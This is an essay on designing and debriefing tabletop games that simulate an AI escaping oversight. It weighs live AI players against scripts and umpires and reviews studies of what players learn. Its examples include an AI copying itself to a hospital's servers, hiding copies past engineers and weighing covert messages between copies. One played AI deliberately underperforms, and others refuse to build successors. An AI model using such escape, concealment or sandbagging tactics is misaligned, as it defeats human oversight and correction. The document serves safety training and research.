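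Intelligence Rising groups players into teams, usually of two or three, and limits their actions, so a dozen people can take part while submitting only eight policy actions a turn. Its designers tried adding other actors in early versions, but those who neither developed advanced AI nor governed the companies that did had few options and tended not to change the outcome much. A designer should therefore ask what each role could do in turn 2 that would change turn 3. In the data-centre game, the designer could cut a foreign minister with nothing to negotiate but should keep the hospital's manager.

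Limiting the AI's actions saves more time when the umpire has to invent them. Cutting an improvised AI from four actions to two saves 9 minutes, while the same cut for a live AI player saves 3. The limit needn't make the AI weak if the umpire treats continuing work, such as copying files or reading e-mail, as a standing order that needs a new ruling only when something interferes.

Organizers can also save time by limiting what actions can be about, since a ruling on a side issue takes as long as one on the main issue. Sentient Futures simplified many parts of play to keep its game moving, and afterwards said that next time it would focus more of the players' actions on animals instead of the race to build AI.

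A second umpire helps most when the two can work at the same time. If one invents the AI's four actions while the other rules on the committee's twenty, the inventing no longer adds to the wait. The turn then takes 36 minutes, 30 to rule on the committee's actions and 6 to rule on the AI's, the same as with a live AI player. With five teams instead of ten roles, it takes 21 minutes. Dividing the rulings is less efficient than it looks, because umpires who rule separately may contradict each other, for example by letting the committee seize a server that the AI has just wiped.

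Written orders save time because the umpire can read them all before ruling, settle conflicting orders together and approve trivial ones with a tick. In a simulation from Contrary Research, each of five teams privately submits one to three actions on its own device each round. A language model then processes all the actions together, describes the outcome and sends each team private feedback. The teams can submit up to 15 actions a round, or 90 over the six rounds, which would take a human umpire 135 minutes at a minute and a half each. The model removes most of that wait, but organisers who want to report what happened still have to read its rulings and check the assumptions behind them.

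The easiest precaution is to time a rehearsal. An umpire can take twenty sample orders, add four for the AI, and time how long it takes to rule on them all and write the notes for the log. If that takes an hour, the designer can cut roles or find a second umpire before the invitations go out.

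## What players learn under each method

Cutting a role saves the umpire's time but takes away somebody's chance to learn. If the data-centre game loses its hospital manager, nobody practises moving patient records against a deadline. The choice of who controls the AI also determines what the committee can practise and who sees the crisis from the AI's position.

### Four kinds of learning

A committee member might leave the game knowing more facts about AI risk, for example that a copied model can run on rented computers in another country. A script should teach such facts best, because its author can check each one with an expert before play and every group hears it. A live AI player may spend the afternoon bargaining and never demonstrate them. But people can also learn these facts from two pages of reading.

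Players can practise a procedure, such as working out who may order the power off and who has the hosting company's night number. They improve by repeating the same steps under the same conditions, which a script provides. A live AI player who bribes the technician in one session and hides in the next gives them two different problems. This variation is more useful later, once they know the steps and want to find out whether the steps still work when someone interferes.

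Reasoning about an opponent who reacts is harder to practise alone. The committee has to consider what the AI knows, predict how it will respond to an order, and see whether the prediction was right. A live AI player should help most with this. Players learn a bad habit from a fixed script, because the AI does the same thing however carefully they have thought about it. An improvised AI can work if the umpire uses only what the AI could know. Otherwise the players learn to predict the umpire, for instance by expecting something dramatic just before the break.

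To see the crisis from the AI's side, a player has to work out what to do given the AI's aims, powers and limited information. With a live AI player, one person out of thirteen does this and the others hear about it afterwards. With a script, the script's author thinks hardest about the AI's position but isn't playing. Only a game such as *The Treacherous Turn*, in which all the players portray one AI, gives everybody that experience.

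### What studies of learning have measured

These expectations are inferred from how the methods work. No published study appears to compare a live AI player with an umpire-controlled AI in a game about AI.

The developers of Intelligence Rising have at least collected data on their players. CSER describes surveys before and after play, observation during it and assessments by the facilitator, and promised publications "shortly". In 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues still called the evaluation of participants forthcoming, and it doesn't seem to have appeared since. Their article reports lessons learned by the three facilitators, not by the players.

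If the evaluation is published, it may not apply to newcomers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in at least 10 of the 43 games, more than half the participants worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Such players already know most of the basic facts. Surveys of a game whose umpires always control the AI also can't show whether players would have learned more with a live AI player.

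Another difficulty is that beliefs about AI can change without a game. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended an event at Harvard. Their average estimate of the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that this risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Nobody knows the true risk, so these changes don't show that the audience became better informed. Likewise, an organiser who finds that players are more worried after a crisis game can't conclude that they are better informed.

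Some studies of games on other subjects do test knowledge. Ofcom (2025), the British communications regulator, randomly assigned 4,201 adults to a game about romance fraud, written guidance on it, or information about something else. It found strong evidence that the game taught people effectively. An AI game needs a similar comparison with written guidance, because reading takes far less of a minister's time. In *Phishing Awareness via Game-Based Learning* (2025), people who played a game about fraudulent e-mails scored 24% higher on a standard quiz than people who hadn't. The players' confidence in spotting such e-mails also rose by 30%, which is good only if their judgement improved enough to justify it.

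Other evidence is weaker. *AgentBnB* (2025) describes a cybersecurity exercise supported by a language model. Four volunteers played it alone for about an hour, then rated their own learning. HvA, a university of applied sciences in Amsterdam, reports that playing roles in a large game about AI ethics helped people understand opposing views, but the game's organisers wrote this before interviewing the players. One person who played both *The Endgame* and the much longer AI Futures exercise thought they had "maybe" learned about as much from each. That is a reason to test whether the extra hours help players learn more, though the two games differ in many other ways.

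World Climate, a role-playing game about United Nations climate talks, shows what players can gain without a live opponent. Players negotiate cuts in emissions, and the computer model C-ROADS calculates the consequences. According to MIT Sloan's *Climate Change*, the first round usually falls short, so the players see the likely harm and negotiate again. *Is the key to sparking climate action a game?* (2018) reports that 81% of the more than 2,000 participants in an eight-country study became more motivated to act on climate change.

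An AI that follows a written decision rule resembles C-ROADS, the climate model used in World Climate, because players can try a plan, see its result and try a better one. But World Climate gives players no practice against an opponent that reads e-mails or plans around a treaty. C-ROADS also rests on decades of measurements, while the odds for a rogue AI are the judgment of whoever wrote them. Players can also leave a game more motivated or more worried without having learned more about the subject.

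The number of participants can also make evidence about learning look stronger than it is. Twelve people on one committee hear the same arguments and share the same luck, so their answers afterwards tend to be alike. Statisticians allow for this with a formula:

equivalent number of independent players = participants ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the size of each committee, and *ρ* measures how alike its members' answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different committees) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.2, then 120 people on ten committees of twelve count as 120 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.2) = 37.5 independent players.

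Organisers can test whether players learned to reason about an opponent, which is more direct than asking them if they feel they learned. A week after the game, organisers can send each player a one-page account of a different crisis, perhaps one involving an AI that runs a port's cranes, and ask what order they would give first. Someone who has learned to think about an opponent will want to know what the AI can see before giving the order. Organisers can also send the page to similar people who haven't played and compare their answers to check whether the game improved players' reasoning.

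### One match against a human opponent

UK Fight Club, a British group that trains with commercial wargames, has used both scripted and human opponents. It considers the scripted opponent in the computer game *Combat Mission Shock Force 2* useful when time is short and players are learning standard tactics. In one training series, it used the scripted opponent in four of the five missions. It found that a human opponent shifts players' attention from what the soldiers and equipment can do to outwitting the other player.

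The group's report describes one match between two of its members, in which a British infantry company attacked a village defended by a separatist militia. Before play, both sides bought extra capabilities from a shared list, so each had to guess what the other would choose. The attacker moved at night because the militia lacked night-vision equipment, but the defender had bought mortars and spotters who had it. The attacker later admitted he should have sealed off the village instead of storming it.

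This is a practitioner's account of two players, and nobody measured whether they learned more than they would have from the scripted opponent. Its best evidence is about the value of the debrief. The players rarely realised when they had the advantage. By the end, both thought they were about to lose, the attacker because of unsustainable casualties and the defender because ammunition had almost run out. Neither knew about the other's trouble, so without a discussion afterwards, each would have left with a wrong account of the match.

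### What the AI's player learns

Adler wrote that his role gave him a perspective on "what it's like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI", one that pursues different values from its makers'. In the title of his essay, he says that the simulation changed how he thinks about AI risk. A live role should provide this kind of learning, although this account comes from one player who was already an AI researcher.

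Communication between AI systems, for example, looks different to the AI player than to the committee. In the data-centre game, the copy at the backup site may want to warn the copy abroad to stay silent, but any message could reveal both. After an hour of weighing that risk, the AI player will probably think that investigators should watch the traffic between machines. The committee may spend that hour discussing which building to switch off and never think about messages between copies.

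The game can't show whether real AI systems would communicate in this way. Evidence about that has to come from the systems themselves. In 2026, for example, Stuff reported that OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another and begun to collaborate.

AI players in other sessions noticed a different problem. In one session of the AI Futures exercise, none of the AIs shared human values, yet they refused to build much smarter successors because they didn't expect to be able to control them, which is the same reason people worry about AI. To the human players, the refusal might have looked like a technical delay or a sign of good intentions.

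The players' reasoning may not hold for real systems. An AI that refuses, like a cautious company, might expect a rival company's AI to go ahead anyway. And if controlling a successor is only slightly too hard for humans, a slightly smarter AI might be able to do it. A designer should therefore treat the refusal as a possibility to explore in another game.

The few published accounts suggest that players in different sessions learned different lessons. The participant who played two variants of the AI Futures exercise wrote mainly about bargaining power and persuasion. A player quoted in *AI 92 Behind the Curve* was struck by how strongly people are drawn towards simply trusting the AIs, even though everyone is doomed if that trust is misplaced. These accounts don't all come from the same session, so the differences could reflect either the session or the player's role. To find out whether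 the other players learn the same things as the person playing the AI, organisers would have to ask everyone in one session the same questions afterwards.

Players can even learn the opposite of what happened. In another AI Futures session, the Western AI was on the humans' side, but only its player knew this. Whenever Western players tried to get it to use its full abilities, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming, which horrified them because they assumed it was hostile. After the game, the AI's player explained that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition to a world with advanced AI. Without that explanation, the others might have remembered the session as a narrow escape from a hostile AI.

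### False lessons

Players can mistake a live AI player's skill, or lack of skill, for a fact about AI. If the person playing the AI works in network security and hides copies of it well, the committee may conclude that AIs are hard to find. Someone who knows nothing about networks might leave traces everywhere and reassure the committee.

Players can also mistake a guess for skill. In the Fight Club match, the defender ordered mortar fire on a place where he thought troops might gather. Many minutes later, it crippled one of the attacker's platoons as it formed up, and the attacker took this as proof that the defender had found the platoon. Similarly, if the AI leaves the main site on a day it had already planned to move, and a raid follows an hour later, the committee may go looking for an informer.

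Giving all committees the same script makes them easy to compare, but it can also make one danger look inevitable. If ten committees all see the AI move to the hospital's computers, 120 people will remember an AI that hid in a hospital, and the ministry may start by inspecting hospitals, even though the move was only the script author's guess.

Players can mistake an umpire's ruling for a forecast. If an umpire gives the engineers a one-in-three chance of believing the AI's message, a player may later tell colleagues that AI fools engineers a third of the time, even though the umpire chose that figure and the game did not test it.

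Dice can mislead players even when the odds are right. Suppose cutting the power unannounced works five times in six. If ten committees try it, the chance that at least one sees it fail is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. A committee that sees the plan fail may then reject it, even though it was a good plan.

Players can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a result that deserves attention. If they lose to a live AI player, they can say they were up against an expert. If the AI followed a script, they can say the author had decided the ending, and if the umpire improvised, they can say the umpire made it up. Each complaint may be correct. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that separate adjudicators can prevent scepticism about a facilitator, whether or not players voice it. Unvoiced doubts do more harm in a debrief because nobody can answer them, so the organisers should collect objections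 on unsigned cards.

The chair can then ask the player what would have made the result believable. An engineer can check a specific answer, such as that copying those files would take two days. But if the player can't imagine accepting any defeat, they were probably objecting to losing.

Some lessons hold no matter who ran the AI. In one AI Futures session, missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, and a participant noticed that Taiwan's chip production had become more important. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 2 a month, a month's production is 2% of the total. After an attack destroys 60 units, the same production is 5% of what remains. This calculation doesn't depend on the AI player's skill or the odds an umpire sets. The session's only evidence about whether anyone would fire the missiles is what its players chose to do.

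### How to run the debrief

Each player should spend five minutes writing down what the AI's goal was, where it is now and why the committee's last plan worked or failed, before anyone reveals the answers. Players who have heard the answers tend to remember having suspected them. The chair of the discussion should not be the AI's player, the script's author or the umpire who ran the AI, because all three have choices to defend.

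After a game with a live AI player, that player reads out every order in sequence, including secret ones, with its stated purpose and what the player knew at the time. The umpires add the odds, the rolls and any vetoes. The AI player then describes the moves they rejected. Next, the chair gives two or three committee members the AI's original briefing and asks what they would have done. If each suggests something different, the AI's move is better evidence about its player than about AI. The chair should also ask whether the committee's orders would still have made sense if the AI had had a different aim, for example if it had wanted to be useful and hadn't minded being switched off.

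A debrief of a scripted game starts with the ground truth about each copy of the AI. The script's author then lays out the branches, including those nobody reached, and shows which order would have led to each. Players need to know which events would have happened whatever they did, and where the script gave two different orders the same result, such as an announced shutdown and a secret one. To explore a different AI, players rewrite its next action as if it had another aim or power and check whether their plan still works. If organisers want to reuse the script, it is better to ask players not to discuss the branches with future groups than to hide the branches, because hiding them leaves players with a wrong explanation of what happened.

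The umpire of an improvised AI opens the sealed page stating the AI's aim, then reads out the log, including turns when the AI did nothing visible. If the AI's choices came from a table, the umpire shows the odds and rolls ten more times on the same line of the table, so players see what else the AI might have done. If the choices came from the umpire's judgement, the umpire names the alternatives and explains why they were rejected.

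Before revealing the odds of an important ruling, the umpire asks each player to write down their own estimate. Suppose the players' estimates of the chance that engineers would notice an unusually large archive run from 10% to 80%. The organisers should then report that range, because the umpire's figure is only one more opinion.

The session in which the AI escaped among the hospital's X-rays needs the first two debriefs, because it had a scripted opening and then a live AI player from turn 3. Suppose nine of the twelve committee members write that the AI is gone. The author then explains that the AI's move to the hospital's computers was fixed, so no order could have prevented it. The AI player reads out the turn 3 order to hide a copy in the archive, and the umpires show the roll that let the copy pass the engineers unnoticed. The chair reminds the committee that it heard about the extra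 disks and asks why nobody followed up.

The committee then considers how other AIs might have acted. One that couldn't write to the disks would have had to use the network, where somebody might have seen it. One that couldn't read e-mail might have lost power without learning of the deadline. One that cared about the patients might have revealed itself to the hospital's manager and helped move the records, which would have made the six-hour delay a good decision.

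Finally, the players list what they have learned, and the chair asks where each item came from.

| What a player concludes | Where it came from | What the organisers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "We let the disks leave without checking them" | The committee's own decision | Report it as this committee's mistake and see whether others repeat it |
| "None of us knew who could examine the disks" | What the players really know about their own organisations | Ask the ministry to fix it now |
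| "The hosting company's e-mail gave the AI time to act" | A power the designer gave the AI | Report it as a risk from any AI that can read e-mail |
| "A rogue AI will hide in hospital records" | The author's choice of site and one player's idea | Treat it as a possibility of unknown likelihood |
| "The engineers wouldn't notice the copy" | The umpires' odds and one roll | Put the question to engineers |

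The first two rows are claims about people, and the game is good evidence for them because real people made the decision and lacked the knowledge. The other three are claims about AI or the world, and they need evidence from outside the game. The organisers should send the list to everyone within a few days, because players will tell their colleagues about the escape and may leave out the die roll.
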